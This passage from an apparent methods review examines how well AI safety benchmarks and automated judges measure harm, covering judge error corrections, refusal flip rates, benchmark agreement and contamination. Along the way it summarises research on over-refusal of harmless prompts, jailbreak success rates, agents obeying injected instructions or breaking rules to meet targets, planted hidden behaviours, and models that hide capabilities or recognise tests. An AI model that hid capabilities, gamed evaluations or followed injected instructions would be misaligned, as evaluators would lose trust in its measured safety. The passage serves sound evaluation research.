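*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the same weakness. It audits four automated judges on responses to harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and concludes that they perform close to chance. However, people labelled only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and they rated 5,205 of these 6,642 responses (78%) harmless. The four judges therefore had to separate harmful responses from harmless ones that a similar system had wrongly flagged. Their accuracy was near 50% on these hard cases, but they could do much better on ordinary output. The audit also contains no harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so its corrections can only lower the attack success rates.

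The researchers had a reasonable excuse for not checking the unflagged responses, since one of their attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of those responses were probably harmless. Medical researchers handle this problem by sampling. In the study of heart disease in children reported in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, every child with a positive screen received a full heart scan, and so did a random sample of those with negative screens. The missing diagnoses were then estimated statistically. Checking a random sample of unflagged responses would similarly have put an upper bound on how much harm StrongREJECT missed. QUADAS-3, a 2026 checklist for diagnostic studies from the University of Bristol, has reviewers assess bias for each estimate rather than once for a whole study. This seems right for *A Coin Flip for Safety*,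 whose figure for false alarms is sound even though its data can't support a figure for missed harm.

Incorporation bias arises when a test's result helps decide the correct answer it is judged against, as when a panel of doctors looks at the new scan before agreeing on a diagnosis. The test is then partly compared with itself. In a pilot study in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the judge was one of the three models under evaluation, and its instructions included the expected behaviour for each item. The person who wrote the items and expected behaviours also supplied the comparison labels. Even with this help, the judge flagged none of the 11 responses, out of 54, that the author considered a safety risk. Its labels matched the author's 72% of the time, although a judge that always answered "no risk" would have scored 80%. On a related label, a larger judge from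 outside the tested group flagged 6 of 7 rule-breaking responses, while the self-grading judge flagged 3.

### From a judge's label to recorded harm

The possible standards for AI risk can be roughly ranked by how close they get to the target condition. Closer standards usually cost more and yield fewer cases.

| Standard | What it can establish | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge's label | The response fits a written description of harm | Very little per response | The judge's own errors; whether the content would work |
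| Expert review | The content is accurate and would be useful to an attacker | Specialists' time | What a real user would manage to do with it |
| Human trials | People do better at a task with the model than without it | Recruits, supervision, sometimes a laboratory | Any step too dangerous to test, so the tasks are stand-ins |
| Behaviour in live use | How often the model misbehaves with real users | Access to private conversations, usually after release | Undetected misuse; whatever happens outside the conversation |
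| Recorded harm | Somebody was hurt | The harm itself | Unreported harm, and harm that nobody traces to the model |

Human labels don't automatically belong on the second rung. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model complied with the request and ignored whether the content was correct, so they counted malicious code that would not run as harmful. This is a legitimate way to study refusals, but it provides fairly little evidence about deployment risk.

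Expert review can also fail simply because one reviewer's ratings are unreliable. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) asked three physicians to review medical answers from AI models. One physician labelled 6% of one set of answers unsafe, then 88% of another, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers. Afrasyab excluded the second set of ratings. A study with only one reviewer would have had little to compare those ratings with.

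Most published scores rely on the least direct evidence of harm, but their readers want to know about the harm itself. As Yu and colleagues point out, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

### Correcting for judge error

A judge flags some responses correctly and others by mistake, and the observed rate is the sum of the two:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

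Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) recounts:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 flags 5% of a model's responses as violations. The true violation rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or 2.3%. In 10,000 responses there would be about 230 real violations. The judge would flag 207 of them, along with 293 safe responses, so most of its flags would be wrong.

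If the same judge flags only 1% of responses, the formula gives a true rate of −2.3%, which is impossible. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 should flag about 3% of responses even when all of them are safe. Either chance lowered the number of flags, or the judge's specificity on these responses is higher than 0.97. The result does not show that the true rate is zero. If the specificity were 0.995, the true rate would be about 0.6%, but a developer would have to demonstrate that specificity. To show with 95% confidence that the judge wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of safe responses, the developer would need to test it on about 600 of them and get no false alarms.

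*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. For the observed rate of 5%, if people had checked the judge on 200 safe and 200 unsafe responses, the interval for the true rate would run from zero to about 4.5%, no matter how many more responses the judge labelled. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, so when violations are rare, it is better to have people label extra safe responses than extra unsafe ones.

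The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same on the responses being scored. This assumption fails badly in Afrasyab's study, which measured how often four models gave overconfident medical answers with a standard prompt and with one that told them to check whether they had enough evidence. The main judge flagged 49.3% of answers with the standard prompt and 24.7% with the other. This judge had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55 against the physicians' labels on a separate set. Correcting for those error rates would turn 49.3% into about 8%, and 24.7% into about −37%, which is impossible. A judge with a specificity of 0.55 would flag about 45% of answers even if all of them were safe, so its specificity must have been much higher than 0.55 with the second prompt.

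A second judge, from a different developer, agreed that the evidence-checking prompt reduced overconfidence, but put the reduction at 13.1 percentage points rather than the first judge's 24.7. Two physicians reviewed cases that the first judge had called unsafe and the second had called safe, and they agreed with the second judge on all 46 that they could assess. The prompt does seem to reduce overconfidence, but the size of the measured reduction depends heavily on the judge.

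### How accurate judges are

Several papers give enough detail to calculate both of a judge's error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four specialised judges on 100 responses, half of them unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) each compared the judge used for its own results with human labels.

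| Source | Judge or setting | Responses | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | WildGuard | 100 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Eiras and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Eiras and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 100 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Eiras and colleagues | ShieldGemma | 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| *SARSteer* | Models that take audio input | 500 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
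| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | Several languages and tenses | 270 | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Agent without memory | 855 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Agent with memory | 855 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

None of these judges has been shown to be specific enough for a measured 1% violation rate to be meaningful. The highest specificity, 0.99, comes from one false alarm among 88 safe responses. Accuracy also varies with the responses being judged. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the same judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses from an agent without stored memories and 17% from one with them. When Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite the responses in the style of a story, the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.88 to 0.64, although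 the human labels did not change.

Published error rates can be misleading too. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a 3.7% false positive rate for its judge and describes the judge as rarely too strict. But it calculates that rate as a share of all 270 responses. The correction requires the false positive rate among safe responses, which is about 13%.

Whether a judge's mistakes make a reported rate too high or too low depends on how common violations are, as well as on which kind of mistake the judge makes more often. Papers often consider only the kind of mistake when they describe their rates as upper or lower bounds. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* concludes that its reported rates of harm are slight underestimates because its judge missed 13 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged only one safe response. With those error rates, the conclusion holds only if more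 than about 9% of responses are truly harmful. Release decisions often concern models with rates well below 9%, where false alarms among the many safe responses would outnumber the misses and the judge would overstate the harm.

Using several judges has limited benefit. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measured agreement between automated judges with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The values ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, though the judges' scores generally showed the same trends when averaged over many responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously about responses to a particular request but disagreed with the human labels.

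### Comparing attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that the judge counts as harmful. Researchers use it to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one jailbreak is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. Solanke found that the benchmarks in his catalogue often used the same metric name despite having different judges and rules for success.

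One reason reported jailbreak success rates differ is the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The rival had one attempt per request, whereas the new method had 392 and was counted as successful if its best response succeeded. A request that gets through 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, to an older Llama model with its settings adjusted to make responses more varied. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

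The requests can also differ in how harmful they are. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" requests about political activities from an earlier study and found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence of danger.

Using the same judge on both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose two models each respond harmfully half of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Its sensitivity is 0.76 and its specificity 0.84 on model A, compared with 0.90 and 0.70 on model B. The judge is then expected to label 46% of A's responses and 60% of B's as harmful, so two equally safe models appear to be 14 percentage points apart.

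Correcting for the judge's errors can make a comparison worse if researchers use one set of error rates for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction formula magnifies any mismatch in error rates, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is small for a weak judge. With the same judge, this quantity was 0.09 for one model's answers to biology exam questions and 0.38 for another's. One such comparison ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler's data concern right and wrong answers, not safety, but the arithmetic is the same. Researchers can address the problem by having people label a sample of responses from each model, though this removes some of the savings from using an automated judge.

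### When there are almost no confirmed cases

All of these corrections rely on somebody being able to identify a harmful response. For catastrophic harm, a benchmark needs to flag models capable of causing it, but there are almost no confirmed examples of such models, so evaluators cannot measure the benchmark's sensitivity directly. Even a handful of examples would give only an imprecise estimate. In Afrasyab's study, the judge flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still ran from 0.61 to 1.00.

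This uncertainty matters a great deal for rule-out claims. A pass on the earlier hypothetical benchmark, with its sensitivity of 0.90, lowered the odds of danger from 1:19 to 1:152. If the sensitivity were 0.50, a pass would lower them only to about 1:30. Specificity is easier to estimate because evaluators have plenty of models that are probably harmless.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers an early theoretical model of what happens when tests miss dangers. The model places danger on a single scale and orders tests by the severity they can detect. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Since the model leaves out false alarms, this estimate is a lower bound on the true level. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, and the chance that tests detect nothing between a given level and the true one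 is e^(−R), where R is the total detection rate over that range.

Suppose a system is at level 10 and the threshold for unacceptable danger is level 5. If the detection rate is 0.5 at every level, the chance that evaluators miss the crossing is e^(−2.5), or 8%. If they have few tests for the most severe dangers, so that the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to e^(−0.9), or 41%. As systems advance into the poorly tested range, the gap between estimated and actual danger also widens, and the results could look reassuringly flat while the danger grows.

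These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has the detection rates the model requires. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which also tests advanced models, and concluded that the rates are difficult to infer from such work. Their model is useful for estimating how an untested range affects an estimate, but it can't be used to tell whether a real set of tests leaves a range untested.

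Evaluators could instead create their own positive cases by deliberately making a model unsafe. This model would serve as a positive control, like the sample known to contain a virus that a laboratory technician runs alongside patients' samples. If that sample comes back negative, the technician distrusts the whole batch. AuditBench, which Solanke describes, takes a related approach by scoring AI investigators on whether they can uncover hidden behaviours in models. Their success depends partly on how the target model was trained.

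That dependence is the main objection to positive controls. A behaviour that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that emerged by accident, another case of spectrum bias. If a benchmark flagged all 20 of 20 models with a planted behaviour, its sensitivity would be above 86% with 95% confidence, but only for models made in the same way. Missing 8 of the 20 would be more informative, because if a benchmark can't detect planted behaviour, there is little reason to expect it to detect anything subtler. Positive controls are also difficult to make for dangerous capabilities. A realistic control for the ability to build a biological weapon would be a model with that ability, so researchers have to settle for something milder.

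Expert forecasts don't require building anything. Specialists could estimate how likely each model is to enable a catastrophe, and evaluators could check whether the benchmark ranks the models in the same order. But the specialists have probably seen the benchmark scores or similar ones, which reintroduces incorporation bias. Evaluators also have little way to find out which forecasters are good at predicting events that have never happened.

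Near misses are at least real events, such as a model giving someone working instructions for an attack that the police then prevent, and they will be more common than catastrophes. However, people find near misses mostly where they are already looking, so a set of them suffers from verification bias. Near misses may also have different causes from the worst outcomes, so a benchmark that predicts clumsy attempts by amateurs might not predict a competent attack. Worrying behaviour in another safety test doesn't count as an independent near miss, since that test may need validating too.

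Medical statisticians also have methods for when the reference standard is missing for some or all patients. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, found 51 methods for studies that verify only some of their patients. Those could improve checks on judges, but for catastrophic harm there is nothing to verify. When no standard exists, the most common approach is latent class modelling, according to *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, which applies it to Chagas disease. This approach treats each patient's true condition as unknown and infers the tests' accuracy from how often they agree. Three pass-or-fail tests produce eight patterns of results. The patterns' shares must sum to one, which leaves seven independent figures, just enough to estimate three sensitivities, three specificities and how common the condition is.

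The usual version of this method assumes that tests err independently among patients with the same true condition. Safety benchmarks probably violate this assumption, because many use similar items and judges, and a model that hid a capability on one test could hide it on all three. The method would then treat the tests' shared error as evidence that the model is safe. It also needs results from many models. Even if the tests agree because they measure something real, they might be measuring general capability rather than danger.

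## Whether scores repeat across runs and agree across benchmarks

Test-retest reliability is how closely a score repeats when a developer runs the same model on the same benchmark again. Checking it requires a second run but no reference standard for whether the model is dangerous. An unreliable score is poor evidence about deployment risk because another run could easily have produced a different score.

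### How to measure reliability

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that receive the same label in both runs. It looks high whenever one label is very common. If a model refused a random 95% of requests in each run, the two runs would agree on about 90% of the items (0.95² + 0.05²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

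The same formula works for two runs or two judges. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) had two automated judges label about 35,000 responses as refusals, partial answers or full answers. The judges agreed on 89.1%. But both called most responses refusals, so they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

When almost every response has the same label, a handful of disagreements can pull kappa close to zero, even if the raters agree on most of them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports a pair of judges that agreed on 86% of 36 responses with a kappa of only 0.21. It makes sense to report both percent agreement and kappa.

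For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models:

intraclass correlation = variance between models / (variance between models + variance between runs)

Suppose repeated runs of one model have a standard deviation of 1 point. The intraclass correlation is 25 / 26 = 0.96 for a varied group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. It is only 0.5 for a few leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, which means half of the variance in their scores is noise. A reliability figure, like sensitivity, may therefore not apply to the models up for release if it was measured on different models in the trial.

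Low reliability limits how valid a score can be, because the score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, the correlation with actual harm could be at most 0.71. A reliable score can still be invalid, because a benchmark can consistently measure something unrelated to harm.

### What differs between two runs

Language models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature 0 the model always produces the most probable next word, and at higher temperatures it produces less probable words more often. A number called the seed starts the random process, so a different seed usually leads to a different answer.

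Answers often vary between runs even at temperature 0. Larsen gave two small models the same prompts five times each at that setting. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text all five times for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The likely cause is that graphics processors handle requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which word the model picks.

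The judge also adds some noise. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but one of Larsen's judges labelled those responses inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. For Llama, this happened with 1 of 643 prompts. Judges can be more consistent. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reports that most models' scores barely changed when a judge rated the same outputs three times.

Small changes to the prompt can have much larger effects. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes tests in which models choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure outcome came first. A safety filter produced the refusals and returned no explanation, so the researchers could not find the cause. Two slightly older Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, never refused.

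Developers who build on a model write a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested models on 36 questions about protein design, using three different system prompts and then none. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other developers. One prompt told the model to refuse when in doubt, so much of this variation probably comes from models following instructions. That is reasonable behaviour, but a refusal rate measured with one system prompt may be a poor guide to a product that uses another.

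The same model can also behave differently depending on how people access it. When *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score a pseudo-scientific claim, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its website, while the same version scored the claim 25 every time through the API. Filters separate from the model may explain some of these differences. Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to Claude Opus 5 and found that half of the refusals came from Anthropic's input filter, which stopped the request before or during the model's answer.

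A provider can change what it serves without changing the model's name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, repeatedly gave the same items to models behind commercial interfaces. A model's results typically differed from its own earlier results on 2.8% of items in one benchmark and 25% in another. The judge in the second benchmark compared answers with reference texts and was sensitive to small changes. After two months, one model's results had changed on 33.6% of items, whereas ordinary variation would have explained changes on about 2%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues concluded that the behaviour behind that name had changed.

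### How often refusals flip

Larsen's study, first released in December 2025, is the most direct test of whether refusals repeat. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Larsen counted a request as flipping if the labels differed among its 20 responses, or among the five at a single temperature.

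| Measure | Models | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | All temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that flipped | Average of four | 7.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |
| Single runs that matched the majority verdict | Llama 3.1 8B only | 98.7% | 90.3% | 92.5% |

These figures measure different things. If a model refuses four times out of five and partly answers once, the request counts as a flip, even though four of the five runs match the majority. The flip rate also rises with the number of runs. A request whose label differs from the usual one 5% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping within five runs and a 64% chance within 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

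The 92.5% is probably slightly too high because each single run is also one of the 20 that decide the majority verdict, a mild case of incorporation bias. However, some of the flips are between a refusal and a partial answer. The overall flip rate falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as unsafe, and to 11.4% if they count as safe.

The overall flip rate depends heavily on requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics and book passages, which were by far the least stable. For 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A developer who worries mainly about weapons would therefore learn fairly little from the overall rate.

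Scores change much less between runs than individual items do, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If 50 of a benchmark's 500 items are coin flips and the other 450 always come out the same way, the standard deviation of the score between runs is √(50 × 0.25) / 500, or 0.7 percentage points. In five identical runs of *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, 16 of the 32 test cases passed on some runs and failed on others, yet the standard deviation of the overall score was only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of several Arabic language models on many benchmarks. Nearly 90% of the scores varied by less than 1 point, and the largest variation, up to 4.2 points, was on a benchmark with only 100 questions.

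Some safety scores vary more from run to run. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares single runs of a safety audit with the combined result of ten runs. For models with their safety training intact, a single run was off by 8.3 points on average. The combined result of nine runs was off by only 0.9 points, partly because those nine were among the ten.

Broadwater (2026) argues in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that testing each prompt only a few times substantially underestimates risk. In 100 attempts per prompt, a small model failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. The argument seems only partly right, because one run per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, however many prompts are unstable. But it can't measure how many prompts would eventually fail, which matters when users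 can ask again. Among Larsen's request-model pairs that produced at least one full answer, the median expected number of attempts to get one was two.

### Whether the flip rates apply to frontier models

Larsen's models are small by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. Patchy evidence from leading models suggests that they respond very consistently to blatant requests and less consistently to borderline ones.

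Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 blatant requests about dangerous proteins, which any well-behaved model should refuse, and gave each one to 19 models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Seven of the models, including GPT-5.5 and four versions of Claude, refused all 75 times. Content filters produced all of Claude's refusals, so they provide little evidence about how consistently the Claude models themselves would refuse.

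For borderline requests, Jordan took harmless prompts that six commercial models had refused once and put them to the same models four more times. The share of prompts that got both a refusal and an answer ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures depend heavily on the rule for resolving disagreements between two judges. Under other defensible rules, GPT-5.6's share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, and Jordan warns against using the figures to rank models. Because the models had already wrongly refused these prompts, the percentages can't be compared with Larsen's. Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee stability in commercial models either. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, GPT-5.1 Chat refused to score the pseudo-scientific claim in 6 of 20 runs at that setting.

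So the 7.8% and 19.4% figures are not good estimates for a frontier model. Borderline requests probably still flip more often than others on such a model. A developer can measure its own model's flip rate by running the benchmark several times with the settings that users will have.

### Sampling error

Repeating a benchmark shows whether the same items produce the same score. To generalise to other requests, a developer also has to consider which items happened to be included. If a model handles 95% of 500 items safely, and the items are independent draws from a larger set of requests, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.0097. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 1.9 percentage points.

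This interval already includes the randomness in the model's answers, but not errors by the judge or the difference between the benchmark's requests and real ones. Either of these could easily be larger than 1.9 points.

Related items, such as the near-duplicates in AdvBench, widen the interval. If items come in groups of m with a correlation of r within each group, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 100 groups of five similar requests and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the interval becomes about plus or minus 3.3 points.

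Repeated runs of the same item are also correlated. For a model that refused 75 times out of 75, Weidener and colleagues give a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100%, calculated as if the 75 trials were independent. But the trials used only 15 prompts. If the model always responded to a given prompt in the same way, there would be only 15 independent trials, and the lower limit would drop to about 80%.

New items usually improve an estimate more than extra runs do. Jordan measured how much Claude Opus 5's compliance with a request changed after it had refused a larger one. With 10 questions asked ten times each (100 responses), the estimate had a margin of plus or minus 19.4 points. With 60 questions asked once each (60 responses), the margin was 12.9 points. Asking all 60 questions ten times each (600 responses) reduced it only to 8.6. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a paper on code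 generation, recommends a pilot of two or three runs and then spending most of the remaining budget on new problems. This is good advice for estimating an average, but a tester worried about one particular catastrophic request has a reason to repeat that request many times.

When two models take the same test, the comparison should use the items on which they differ. Suppose model A handles 95% of 500 items safely and model B handles 93%. If the scores are treated as coming from separate tests, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of 2.9 points, which makes it inconclusive. But if only A was safe on 15 items and only B was safe on 5, the margin is 1.96 × √(20 − 10²/500) / 500, or 1.7 points, and the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

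Many published comparisons rely on single runs and small differences in score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points on such benchmarks. These scores measure the capability of agents, whose runs have more chances to diverge because they involve many steps. Safety benchmarks for agents presumably have the same problem.

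### The item response model

Reliability concerns one benchmark at a time. If several benchmarks all measure safety, one might also expect them to agree about which models are safe. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a way to check this. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model gives the safe response to an item is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

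Here θ is the model's ability, meaning its overall tendency to respond in the way the benchmark rewards. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance changes with ability around that point. For example, if an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, models with abilities of 1 and −1 respond safely 88% and 12% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, they respond safely 62% and 38% of the time, so the item distinguishes them much less well. Researchers estimate all these parameters together from a table of which models responded safely to which items.

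Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied this method to 192 models and eight benchmarks with more than 5,000 items. They estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete results, they used factor analysis to look for a few underlying qualities that could explain the correlations between abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

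| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | HarmBench and SORRY-Bench: 0.89. Each with OR-Bench-Hard: between −0.67 and −0.77 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | With refusal strictness: 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | With each other: 0.58. With refusal strictness: 0.65 |

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and models score higher by answering them. The negative correlations mean that models that refuse more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A high HarmBench score could therefore reflect general caution rather than skill at recognising harm. Averaging the two scores would partly cancel out their differences and make the result hard to interpret.

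Weidener and colleagues found a similar problem in biology. They wrote 47 sets of three research questions, and the questions within each set differed mainly in how dangerous the protein was. They scored each model by its refusal rate on the most dangerous versions minus its refusal rate on the benign ones, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than earlier versions but was much worse at distinguishing dangerous questions from benign ones.

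HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, so the correlation of 0.89 between them is reassuring. But it also means that passing both is not much better evidence than passing one. With the earlier hypothetical likelihood ratio of 0.125 for a pass, one pass would lower the odds of danger from 1:19 to 1:152. A second, independent pass would lower them to 1:1,216, but if the second benchmark merely repeated the first, they would stay at 1:152.

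The third factor is more doubtful. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, as HarmBench does, so the two should belong to the same factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks whose judge searches for set phrases, such as the usual openings of a refusal, and they may form a group partly because they share this crude method. Jordan found that this kind of judge overstated the refusal rate of GPT-5 mini (32.8% against 20.9% from better judges) and understated that of Opus 5 (7.0% against 11.5%). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the existence of at least two factors to be robust, and they caution that their names for the factors are just summaries.

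### Benchmarks that rank models differently

Li and colleagues found much less agreement when they ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to reach a performance target. The table gives the share of unsafe results for four of the models.

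| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement between the benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would give a W of about 0.25 on average, so there was no sign of agreement.

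The result is weaker evidence of real disagreement than it looks. Ten of the eleven models scored exactly 0% on InjecAgent, so one of the four benchmarks barely distinguished between them. AgentHarm used 50 tasks per model, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. The 95% interval is 1% to 13% for a score of 4%, and 6% to 24% for a score of 12%. Noise like this lowers the agreement between rankings even when the benchmarks measure related qualities. AgentDojo ranked the models fairly consistently across four simulated workplaces, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, so that benchmark at least seems to measure something stable.

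More fundamentally, tests of different risks, such as the three agent benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, need not rank models alike. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) decline to check their six benchmarks against one another because they consider the comparison ill-posed when benchmarks target different harms. This seems right, though disagreement is more worrying between two benchmarks meant to test the same thing, as AdvBench and HarmBench are.

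### Safety scores that track capability

Safety benchmarks can also agree with one another because they all largely measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks with a single measure of capability, which accounted for around 70% of the variation in performance on ordinary benchmarks. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with this measure. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. For a release decision, the danger is that a model's safety score would improve just as the model became able to do more harm.

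Later results suggest that the relationship between capability and safety scores depends a great deal on the benchmark. PropensityBench found that capability was largely decoupled from propensity. In the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explains 47% of the variance, which leaves more than half that no single quality, including capability, could account for. The relationship can also run the other way. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% results on AgentDojo to highly capable agents that follow every instruction they read, including the malicious ones.

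A less capable agent may look safer because it can't carry out the harmful task. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 report only a safety result and don't measure whether the agent can do useful work. On those benchmarks, a reader can't distinguish an agent that declined to do harm from one that tried and failed.

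## Contamination, and models that recognise a test

Contamination is a model's exposure to test items or their answers before or during a test. It can raise the model's score, and repeating the test won't expose the problem, just as repeating an eye test won't expose a patient who has memorised the chart. A model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, even if it has never seen the items. Both problems make a score worse evidence about deployment risk, but they don't always make a model look safer than it is.

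### How contamination changes a score

Developers train language models on text from the web, which can include benchmark items and their answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 25% of a benchmark's items and can answer 60% of the others unaided. It will score 25% + (75% × 60%) = 70%.

On a benchmark of dangerous capabilities, this inflated score overstates the danger. A rule-out claim can still hold, because a model that tries its best and scores badly despite having seen leaked answers probably lacks the capability. Contamination weakens a rule-in claim more. A model that has memorised hazardous facts does know them, but it is mainly uncertain whether the model can do more than answer the benchmark's items.

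The effect of contamination on a refusal benchmark is harder to predict. Web pages that quote AdvBench requests as examples of harmful prompts might teach a model to refuse them, while pages that show successful jailbreaks might teach it to comply.

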